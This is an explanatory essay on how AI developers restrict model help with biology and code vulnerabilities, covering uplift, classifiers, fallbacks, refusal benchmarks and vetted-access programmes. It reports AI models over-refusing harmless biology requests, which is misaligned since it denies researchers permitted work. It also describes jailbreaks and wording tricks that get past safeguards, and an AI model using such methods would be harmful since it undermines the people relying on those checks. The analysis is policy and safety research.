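# Safety restrictions on AI in the life sciences and code vulnerability scanning, and who should decide them

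## Why AI help with biology and software flaws is restricted, and how

Companies that build general-purpose AI models limit the help those models give in a few fields, chiefly biology, chemistry and computer security. Someone who asks a chatbot about a virus, or asks it to find weaknesses in a program, may get a refusal, a reply from a weaker model, or a notice that only approved users have full access. The companies themselves set most of these rules, especially the few frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train the most capable models. In June 2026, for instance, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards around biology and security. It also released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as the same model with some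 of those safeguards lifted.

### Dual use

A method or piece of knowledge is dual use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, shows how closely the two can be linked. May's *Captopril* (2012) traces the drug to the venom of a Brazilian pit viper, which indigenous tribes put on their arrowheads. In 1948, Brazilian scientists found that animals injected with the venom produced a substance that lowers blood pressure by widening the blood vessels. A few years later, Sérgio Ferreira found a component of the venom that makes this drop in blood pressure larger and longer. Bryan's *From snake venom to ACE inhibitor* (2009) reports that work in a London laboratory in 1968 showed that the venom blocks an enzyme the body uses to raise its blood pressure. The American company Squibb then looked for a pill that would do the same. Its chemists tested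 about 2,000 compounds at random without success. They changed their approach in March 1974 and had captopril 18 months later, after another 60 compounds.

At each stage these researchers wanted to know how a poison makes blood pressure collapse and which part of it causes the collapse, which a poisoner would also want to know. Even the finished drug could have a similar effect, since the doses that doctors first recommended after the 1981 launch were far too high and caused serious falls in blood pressure.

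The software case is simpler. Suppose a company has an AI model scan its source code and the scan finds a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. The company's engineer can use the result to write a repair, but an intruder who runs the same scan gets the same result and can use it to write an exploit, the code or method that turns the flaw into a working attack. Anthropic uses this example to explain why it does not try to block all security work. It also cites a long-held view among security specialists that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix. Defenders have less of this advantage in biology, because a vendor can ship a software repair in days, while a vaccine takes far longer to make and deliver. This may be part of why Anthropic's first restrictions on biology were so much broader than its restrictions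 on code.

### Uplift, and why the comparison matters

Developers decide what to restrict by looking at uplift, the ability a person gains from an AI model beyond what other available tools already give. If they judged by danger alone, they would have to block much of what is in any university library. Withholding a textbook fact denies an honest student an answer but delays by perhaps a minute an attacker who can find it with a search engine.

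Anthropic illustrates the point with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month. A jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) that made a model find it then would have provided large uplift. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak producing the same output would score zero on the company's draft severity scale.

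Measuring uplift in biology is much harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard study design, in which researchers give one group of people an AI model and another only the internet, then compare how well each does. Laws and treaties rule out testing this on real weapons, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Early studies found little or no effect, but their samples were small and their participants perhaps unrepresentative. A more recent study found that AI helped substantially with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. The report also notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That result measures what the model knows, and a novice using it may still lack the necessary equipment, materials and manual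 skill.

It also matters who the model helps. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

Measuring risk against other available tools can understate the risk from the AI industry as a whole. Those tools include rival AI models, so each release raises the baseline for the next one, and several developers who each add a little beyond the others may together add a great deal. The comparison still makes sense for a single company, because blocking what everyone else supplies protects nobody.

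### The layers of restriction

No single safeguard is reliable, so developers combine several, a practice they call defence in depth. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) sorts the main safeguards by whether they act on the model, its deployment or the decision to release it.

The earliest restriction developers can apply is to filter the training data, removing text that would teach dangerous skills. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained without material on dual-use biology kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge. This resistance makes filtering attractive for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work in which undoing the effects of filtering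 took orders of magnitude more computation than undoing safeguards added after training.

However, filtering can also remove useful knowledge. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out that vaccine research and pathogen modification draw on overlapping data, so removing all of it would ruin the model for medicine. Filtering also withholds the knowledge from every user, including virologists who are entitled to it. A user can still paste the missing knowledge into a request, and a model may piece together a dangerous ability from harmless sources.

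Developers can leave dangerous knowledge in a model and train it to refuse harmful requests. The model can then explain how vaccines work but refuse to help make a weapon. It is still capable of helping, though, and jailbreaks can get it to do so. Developers can train against known jailbreaks, but attackers look for new ones. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. Anyone with modest skill can train the refusals out of an open-weight model.

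A classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the main model, that reads requests and answers and blocks those it scores as risky. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's staff write rules about what to allow and what to block, produce training examples from the rules, and train the classifier on them. The developer can retrain the classifier in weeks without changing the main model. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests (false positives) and let harmful ones through (false negatives). With a given classifier, a developer can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

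Many developers would rather block too much than too little. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks a band of requests it believes are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, so as to miss fewer harmful ones. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, because a trick that gets slightly past the classifier may reach only the requests in this band. Developers can shrink the margin without reducing safety by improving the classifier, but not by simply moving the threshold for blocking.

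When a request is blocked, a less capable model may answer in place of the one the user chose, which is called a fallback. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 at launch passed certain requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The substitute may do nearly as well for somebody asking what a blood test means, but not for a scientist who needs the stronger model. A fallback is also only as safe as the weaker model behind it. Anthropic reported at launch that safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes users who never ask about biology, and most requests in biology and chemistry did fall back.

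A person can divide a harmful project into questions that each look innocent, so developers monitor accounts for patterns across many requests and can suspend users they catch. This requires keeping records. Anthropic began to hold all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including that of business customers, and said it would not use the data for training. Businesses with confidential material had reason to dislike this, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that by September the company was introducing safeguards for them that it described as equivalent to keeping no data. However, monitoring often detects misuse only after the model has answered, and it covers only the developer's own service, so it misses an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

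The layers described so far infer users' intentions from text. A trusted access programme instead checks who the user is, and gives vetted people or organisations a model with fewer restrictions. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that this would give verified users specialised knowledge while keeping it from adversaries, and that the developer would no longer have to guess intentions from wording alone. The title overstates the paper's case, because the paper leaves open how verification should work. Vetting can establish that an applicant works at a laboratory, but not what that person, or someone who steals the login, will do next year.

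The last resort is to withhold the model. Anthropic did this in part in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyberdefenders and providers of critical software. Unless someone steals the model's files, withholding it prevents the general public from misusing it, but also from putting it to good use. The protection is temporary, too. The 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so withholding a model delays public access to similar capabilities by months. That delay is worthwhile if someone uses it to repair software or prepare defences.

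How well layered safeguards work depends on whether they fail on the same requests. Two safeguards that each miss one harmful request in ten would together miss one in a hundred only if their failures were independent. A jailbreak that disguises a request well enough to fool the model may well fool the classifier too.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Harmful requests are presumably rare, which greatly affects a classifier's results. In a hypothetical case, a model receives 1,000,000 biology questions, 10 of them harmful. The developer can run its classifier at a strict setting, which catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, or at a looser setting, which catches 90% and wrongly blocks 0.1%.

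| Setting | Harmful requests stopped, on average | Harmful requests missed, on average | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (99% and 1%) | 9.9 | 0.1 | about 10,000 |
| Looser (90% and 0.1%) | 9 | 1 | about 1,000 |

At the strict setting, with an error rate of 1%, the classifier stops about 10 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 1,000 blocked requests is harmful. At the looser setting, the share is about one in 110. Moving from the looser setting to the strict one stops, on average, 0.9 more harmful requests and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, or about 10,000 harmless requests for each additional harmful one.

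That number depends on the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. If 1,000 of the million requests were harmful instead of 10, it would fall to about 100. Developers can only estimate the base rate, because they don't know how many harmful requests they miss.

The table also assumes that each attacker tries once. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, at least one would succeed about 10% of the time at the strict setting and about 65% of the time at the looser one. This favours strictness and, equally, account monitoring, since a run of blocked attempts from one user is a warning sign.

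### When to block

A short calculation turns the trade into a rule. Let *p* be the probability that a particular request is harmful. Let *H* be the cost of answering a harmful request and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Answering then has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*, because the developer does damage by blocking only if the request was harmless. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

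*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

Adding *p* × *B* to both sides gives *p* × (*H* + *B*) > *B*, and hence the rule:

**block when *p* > *B* / (*H* + *B*)**

If answering a harmful request were as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer would block whatever was more likely harmful than not. If it were 99 times as bad, the threshold would be 1%. If it were 10,000 times as bad, the ratio at which the invented classifier's strict and looser settings are equally good, the threshold would be about one in 10,000. A developer who accepts that ratio should block a request that is 99.9% likely to be harmless. This safety margin follows from a high enough *H*, though it may look like timidity to the person it blocks.

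The rule also shows what the other measures do. Uplift belongs in *H*, which should count only the harm that the answer adds. If a search engine would have supplied the same information, *H* is close to zero and almost nothing justifies a block. A fallback lowers *B*, since a weaker answer is better than none. Vetting lowers *p* for the people who pass it. A developer can therefore have good reasons to relax a restriction while still caring just as much about catastrophe.

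Testing may improve the estimate of *p*, and uplift studies can help estimate *H*, but setting the ratio of *H* to *B* also requires a value judgement. It means weighing a small chance of mass death against a very large number of ordinary losses, such as a student's unanswered question or a drug project that runs weeks late, when the losses and the protection fall to different people. Suppose one well-informed person puts the ratio at a thousand and another puts it at a million. If a request had a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the first would answer it and the second would block it, even if they agreed on every fact about the request.

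Societies make such judgements when they license a power station or decide how safe an aircraft must be, and in those industries the accepted level of risk is often an explicit number that outsiders can dispute. Bengio and colleagues observe that the safety frameworks of AI developers typically contain no such number. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, it explained that misuse could be catastrophic, which is a reason for a high ratio but not for any particular one. The figure stays implicit in the setting of a classifier. Whoever chooses that setting decides what counts as safe for everyone who uses the model, which leaves open who has the right to choose it and who bears the consequences.

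## Claude Fable 5's filter on biology questions

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its classifier blocked almost every question about biology. This was intentional, because the classifier could not yet reliably separate help with a biological weapon from ordinary science. Blocked questions went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead while Anthropic refined the classifier. The Decoder reported at the launch that Anthropic also planned to give selected researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards.

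### From the launch to December 2026

The filter was so wide that it caught many people with no connection to a laboratory. Anthropic later said a narrower filter would allow uses such as interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology, and would give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. Presumably the first filter had been turning away people with such requests. The company wrote that it had known legitimate users would find the launch filter frustrating.

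Some working biologists were unhappy with AI safeguards even before Fable 5 existed. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle, who described his daily experience with frontier AI in May 2026 as "one of frustration". Fable 5 was a stronger model, but they could not use it for biology. For a time nobody could use it. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported that a US government order over a cybersecurity jailbreak led Anthropic to take the model offline within days of the launch.

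On 7 August Anthropic announced a rebuilt classifier. Over several weeks its staff had rewritten the rules that define what the classifier should block, this time describing the harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, made new training data from the revised rules, then retrained and tested the classifier. More detailed rules can separate a parent's question about measles symptoms from a question about growing the virus, whereas a rule covering anything to do with infectious disease would put both in the same class.

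In Anthropic's testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, so Fable 5 would now handle roughly 85 of every 100 biology questions that the launch filter diverted. If the new classifier still catches everything it should, those 85 questions were harmless by Anthropic's standards.

The figure is an average over all users of Anthropic's products, so a virologist may notice no change even though someone asking about cholesterol may never see a fallback again. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

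The announcement gave no matching false-negative rate, so an outsider cannot tell how Anthropic achieved the reduction. The company may have made the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may only have chosen a looser setting, which in the previous section's invented example meant missing ten times as many harmful requests. Anthropic says the classifier did get better at telling them apart, and its diagram of the change shows harmful and dual-use requests on the blocked side of both the old and new boundaries. But the company says only that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful requests.

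Anthropic could settle the matter by running both versions on the same set of harmful test requests, with and without jailbreaks, and publishing the share each blocked. It would have good reason to keep the missed requests secret, since attackers could use them to find the filter's weaknesses, but the percentages would reveal much less.

Anthropic's definition of an error also makes the classifier's record look better than a scientist would judge it. The company counts a false positive only when the classifier flags a request outside the scope of its rules, and those rules cover dual-use research. If a vaccine researcher asks how to grow a virus and Fable 5 passes the question to a weaker model, Anthropic records no error, even though the request was harmless.

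Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* presents the model as a partial answer to customer feedback on safeguards and other matters. But as of December 2026, little has changed for professional biology. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a large fraction of dual-use biology requests to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are still switched to another model, now Claude Opus 5, and the company does not recommend any of the three for professional research or drug development. The classifier also checks everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a scientist's innocent question about a paper in a folder can trigger a block.

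Anthropic also bills customers for biology requests that it blocks before the model has produced any output, and charges separately for the substitute's answer. It says the purpose is to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It also says that biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, but the company's definition of a false positive makes this less reassuring to a virologist.

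Opus 5.5, which is more capable than its predecessor, Opus 5, also has a filter similar to Fable 5's. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5 or Opus 5.5* explains that Opus 5 has no biology fallback because it is weaker than Fable 5 at long research projects that could lead to dangerous discoveries. Biologists with dual-use questions are therefore limited to Opus 5's level of capability, even as more capable models improve, unless they are admitted through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which vets research organisations.

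### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic defends the filter by saying that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that its own assessments show the model could give a malicious user significant uplift. It cites the US intelligence community's judgement, in its 2026 threat assessment, that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. It also points out that legitimate and malicious work can look identical. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

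The last of these points is hard to dispute, and some evidence suggests that people disguise their purposes. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that between December and August Anthropic disrupted five cases in which users might have been working towards biological weapons. Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more potent in order to study them. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely get round its access controls, though it did not claim that an attack was near. This account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its restrictions were necessary. Work of this kind can also have a legitimate purpose.

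The claim about uplift matters most. Outside researchers have measured uplift from earlier models, with mixed results.

### Trials of AI help in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used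 AI.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). Those with AI did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. They also tended to get further through each procedure before they failed. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

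So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so its result does not prove that AI doesn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect on novices using mid-2025 models is therefore unlikely, but anything from slight harm to substantial help remains possible.

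A later analysis suggests that those models were part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks with other researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied collection before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces with the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

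On the first count, only 21% of the people who seemed to have a sound plan succeeded, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle. The figure is 41% on the second count. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the AI, and the researchers found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. Better advice would probably have raised the success rate, though perhaps not to 41% for everyone, because the people who spotted the right pieces may also have been more careful workers.

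AI makes a much larger difference when the whole task takes place on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Ten of the novices had no science background and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had technical training and usually did one programming task each, either with AI or without it. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it, with a range from 2.63 to 6.87. With AI, they also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests where the two groups could be compared. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, so the novices were not getting all the help available. Nearly 90% of participants reported little trouble getting dual-use information despite the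 models' safeguards.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar with models released up to October 2025. Non-experts who used AI to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set, compared with people who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described this as making success "almost five times more likely", but odds are not the same as likelihood. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54%, which is 2.7 times as high.

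Transformer also reported a more worrying finding from AISI's internal studies. In contrast to the Cambridge trial, they found that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. AISI mentioned this research in its report and said it aimed to publish more of the results later, so outsiders had no details to compare with the Cambridge trial. Another laboratory comparison, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), recruited staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done such work, but it was a pilot with at most ten participants, too few for a conclusive result.

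These studies make it likely that by 2025 AI was already much better than the internet at helping a beginner plan dangerous work, but they leave it uncertain how much AI helped a beginner carry the work out. None of them tested Fable 5, which came out a year after most of the models involved, so the weak laboratory result can neither refute nor support Anthropic's claim. The main evidence that Fable 5 provides significant uplift is the company's own assessment.

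The people in the trials also differed from those Anthropic mainly describes. A state weapons programme has laboratories and trained staff, so a lack of equipment or manual skill wouldn't hold it back as it did the undergraduates in Cambridge. Trials with novices don't show whether such a team would gain more than a novice from good planning advice, or less because it already employs people who can plan.

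According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices. This is a low standard of proof, but it is defensible when the possible harm is a pandemic, and it justifies some filter. How broad the filter should be depends on how well it identifies dangerous requests.

### Two tests of what models refuse

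Two benchmarks published in 2026 help to show what happens to a biologist's question after Fable 5 passes it to another model. Neither gives a score for Fable 5 among its main results, but both tested Opus 4.8, the model that originally answered the questions Fable 5 blocked. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, and Anthropic says that Opus 5, the current substitute, uses similar ones for biology.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models answer direct questions. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts and sorted them by risk into sets, each with a view on who should get an answer.

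| Set | Prompts | What the prompts ask about | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow range of the most dangerous topics | No general user and no ordinary researcher |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Legitimate research methods that someone could misuse | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including general questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

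The researchers gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. For the first two sets, they counted a refusal as correct because they were testing what the general public could obtain. Scores ranged from 5.6% for the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.8 refused about 95% of prompts. On the harmless set, most models answered more than 98% of prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Opus 4.7 78.7%. The other strict Claude models answered between 86% and 89%.

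The strictest models wrongly refused between a tenth and a quarter of the harmless prompts. Ordinary users would see a lower rate, because SecureBio deliberately filled much of the harmless set with questions close to dangerous subjects. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes the wrongful refusals to misjudgements of these borderline questions and expects that defining the boundary more clearly would reduce them. Anthropic took much the same approach when it rewrote its rules in August.

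Even the four strictest models wrongly answered some prompts, and more than 40% of these were on a single theme, which the researchers do not name for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. A classifier can evidently be far too broad in one area and still miss dangerous prompts in another.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) uses longer tasks of the kind a scientist might give an AI agent, usually with data files attached. Sixty-one are routine tasks adapted from published research. In one, the user asks for molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as a scientist developing an antivenom might. Another 46 are fictional and contain a hazard that the wording of the request does not reveal. In one, the user asks for help producing a protein that can be identified as a toxin only by analysing the attached file.

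The study tested ten models, most of them in two software set-ups, for a total of 16 configurations. These refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with hidden hazards, and Opus models were the strictest on both. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the developer's filter before the model had begun to reason. For instance, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model itself refused only 4%.

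The filters stopped more good work than bad partly because of how the benchmark was designed. The authors wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid words that would trigger a filter, while the routine tasks are full of them, so any system that reads only the request would do badly. Models that were strict on one set were also strict on the other, from which the authors infer that surface wording drives refusals. The same pattern would appear if some developers had chosen lower thresholds for refusal than others. Boyle, whose complaint about frontier AI appears above, is one of the authors, and LatchBio, which ran the tests, has an interest in AI tools that biologists can use. The benchmark still exposes a weakness in filters that judge a request by its vocabulary, because someone who wants to hide a purpose will choose words carefully.

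Wintermute and colleagues hoped models would do better if they could examine the data first. When asked to judge a task's risk instead of performing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of hazardous tasks, up from 13%. The gain is small, and the researchers call the estimate preliminary because filters blocked so many of the runs.

The two benchmarks seem to disagree about how common wrongful refusals are. Much of the gap comes from how they sort requests. BioSecBench-Refusal may count a working virologist's task as routine because a journal has published similar work, while BioTIER would reserve a question about the same method for verified scientists and score a refusal as correct. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies BioTIER to the developers' own model and cautions that a high refusal rate does not measure the harm of refusing legitimate requests. Neither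 benchmark can determine how dual-use research should be classified, since that is a decision about acceptable risk.

Results from other companies' models offer some support for Anthropic's claim that a filter can get better at either blocking risky questions or allowing harmless ones without getting worse at the other. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July, only weeks after the first run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly refused 73.5% of the risky prompts, up from 45.5%, and answered nearly as many of the harmless ones as before. LatchBio later found that Grok 4.6 had the best combined score on hidden hazards and routine research of any model it had tested. So the August revision could have cut wrongful blocks by 85% without reducing safety, but only Anthropic's own test results could show that it did.

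### Whether the broad filter was worth its cost

Anthropic defends the launch filter by arguing that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. The revision came 59 days after the launch, which fits that estimate. Compared with a delay, the filter did biologists very little harm. They would have used Opus 4.8 for everything during a delay, but with the filter they needed it only for biology and could use Fable 5 for programming or writing whenever it was online. Programmers and lawyers gained from the earlier release, and hardly anyone was worse off than before it.

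This argument would be good if delay were the only alternative, but Anthropic had others. In June it was already planning special access for selected biologists, and it could have tried to have that ready for the launch. It could also have started earlier on the detailed rules it wrote that summer. In Anthropic's favour, some wrongful blocks come to light only when users report them, and the company asks users to do so. But it also earned money from an earlier release, which gave it a reason to launch quickly with a crude filter rather than later with a good one.

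The 85% fall in blocks is a poor measure of how much less the filter now hinders users. Most of the blocks Anthropic removed were on everyday health questions, which the older model could probably answer almost as well. Requests from a chemist designing a drug still fall back to the older model, and those are the blocks that hinder users most.

The comparison with a delay also does not cover the months since August. Programmers have had the model for half a year, and nobody's access to it now depends on keeping virologists out. The remaining restriction has to be justified by uplift alone, and the strength of that justification depends on the request. DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download, answered 379 of the 398 risky BioTIER prompts. The benchmark did not check whether its answers were accurate or complete, but where they were, the same answers from Fable 5 would add little. The case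 for restriction is stronger for long projects that weaker models cannot manage, which is also where Anthropic says Fable 5 differs from Opus 5. A filter that followed this reasoning closely would allow more short technical questions about viruses and toxins and focus on extended design work.

Such a filter would still block drug chemists, whose work is often the kind of extended design that Fable 5 does best. Better rules can do little about this if the classifier's only input is the request, because a chemist and a poisoner may send the same one.

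## Vetted access for life scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic

When a developer can't tell from a request's wording whether the sender is a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm, it can check who the sender is. OpenAI and Anthropic both run trusted access programmes for the life sciences and deal mainly with organisations. An approved organisation gets a model with looser safeguards and takes on some responsibility for how its staff use it.

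### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Its first vetted access scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is open only to "select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI", which apply through their account representative. OpenAI considers each applicant's biosafety and security controls and intended use of the model. Admitted institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block anything associated with weapons.

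On 16 April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life science research. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first customers. At launch, only enterprise customers in the United States could qualify for access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. Other scientists could use a free plugin, described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind*, that connects the company's ordinary models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources.

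OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form for this preview, required the research to be legitimate and have a clear public benefit. The organisation needed a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff and a named person accountable for safety. It also had to restrict the model to people with an approved need for it and protect their accounts from intruders. Whoever submitted the form then had to pass a government ID check and supply basic business information. OpenAI thus verified one person's identity and relied heavily on the organisation to decide which of its scientists to trust.

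OpenAI later opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide, including the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, when it announced an updated model in *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* (2026). It also let qualified organisations without an Enterprise account use a workspace that OpenAI manages for them. The research preview ended on 11 September.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, a safety report on the updated model, the model's biological and chemical abilities met the company's threshold for High capability but not the one for Critical. The company's own Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards for the release.

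Under the current rules in *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, OpenAI divides access into two tiers, Discovery and Research. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. It uses the older Rosalind 5.5 model, with stricter monitoring. Research is for "frontier biological work" and includes GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI offers to a limited set of approved organisations. Discovery users need a further review to move to Research.

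OpenAI requires organisations to have an Enterprise or Business agreement before they apply. University laboratories in the United States can instead use an Academic Plan, which offers free seats but no API access, which a laboratory would need to call the model from its own software. Applicants must either lead a university laboratory or have authority to represent an organisation, so an independent scientist doesn't qualify, even with a doctorate and a government ID.

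Scientists may benefit more from the looser safeguards than from the specialised model. In OpenAI's own tests, the updated GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5% on medicinal chemistry against 25.1% for the general-purpose GPT-5.5, and 21.6% against 20.4% on genomics. It led by more on questions about real laboratory protocols, with 63.2% against 55.8%. Going by these scores, a scientist without access would lose fairly little if GPT-5.5 answered every question, but OpenAI's filter blocked many of the routine biology tasks that LatchBio tested it on. The scores don't cover GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which may have widened the gap between the specialised and general-purpose models.

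### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic introduced its Life Sciences Verification Program in September 2026. Approved scientists use Claude Mythos, the less restricted version of Claude Fable. Anthropic said participants would get safeguards suited to professional life sciences research and development, and that all other safeguards would stay in place. Approval therefore does not allow a biologist to use Mythos to write exploits.

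Anthropic developed the programme "in partnership with the US government" and also worked with the government to enrol the first participants. When Mythos 5.1 launched, only a set of US organisations had access, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to admit more organisations in the US and abroad. A foreign laboratory could therefore have satisfied Anthropic that it was safe and still had to wait. Anthropic did not explain how it and the government divide the decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government can veto an applicant or only advises on the general rules.

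By December the programme covered a newer model, Mythos 5.2, and life science researchers could apply for it. Anthropic has been inconsistent about whether individuals can qualify. In September it offered Mythos 5.1 to "vetted individuals and organizations", but its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes that model as available to vetted organisations.

According to the same page, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened, so approval hardly matters for much of science, but it matters a great deal for protein design. One test was to design binders, which are new proteins that attach to a chosen target and are a first step towards many drugs. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on it, and the weaker Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards switched off. As with GPT-Rosalind,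 a protein designer may therefore gain more from having safeguards removed than from using the stronger model.

### A small virology group applies

Suppose a professor at an American state university leads a six-person virology group. The group studies how a mosquito-borne virus enters human cells, in the hope of finding a drug that stops it. Their university has no Enterprise agreement with OpenAI. The example is invented, but its steps follow the companies' published rules.

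At OpenAI, the application would go roughly as follows.

1. The professor applies through the Academic Plan. A doctoral student could not do this unless the group had made the student its designated lead. The same group in Brazil would be ineligible for the plan and would need an Enterprise or Business agreement.
2. OpenAI verifies the applicant and the laboratory. The professor cannot rely on an approval that the chemistry department already holds, because a university email address doesn't extend one laboratory's approval to another. The application could fail here if the documents don't establish who runs the group.
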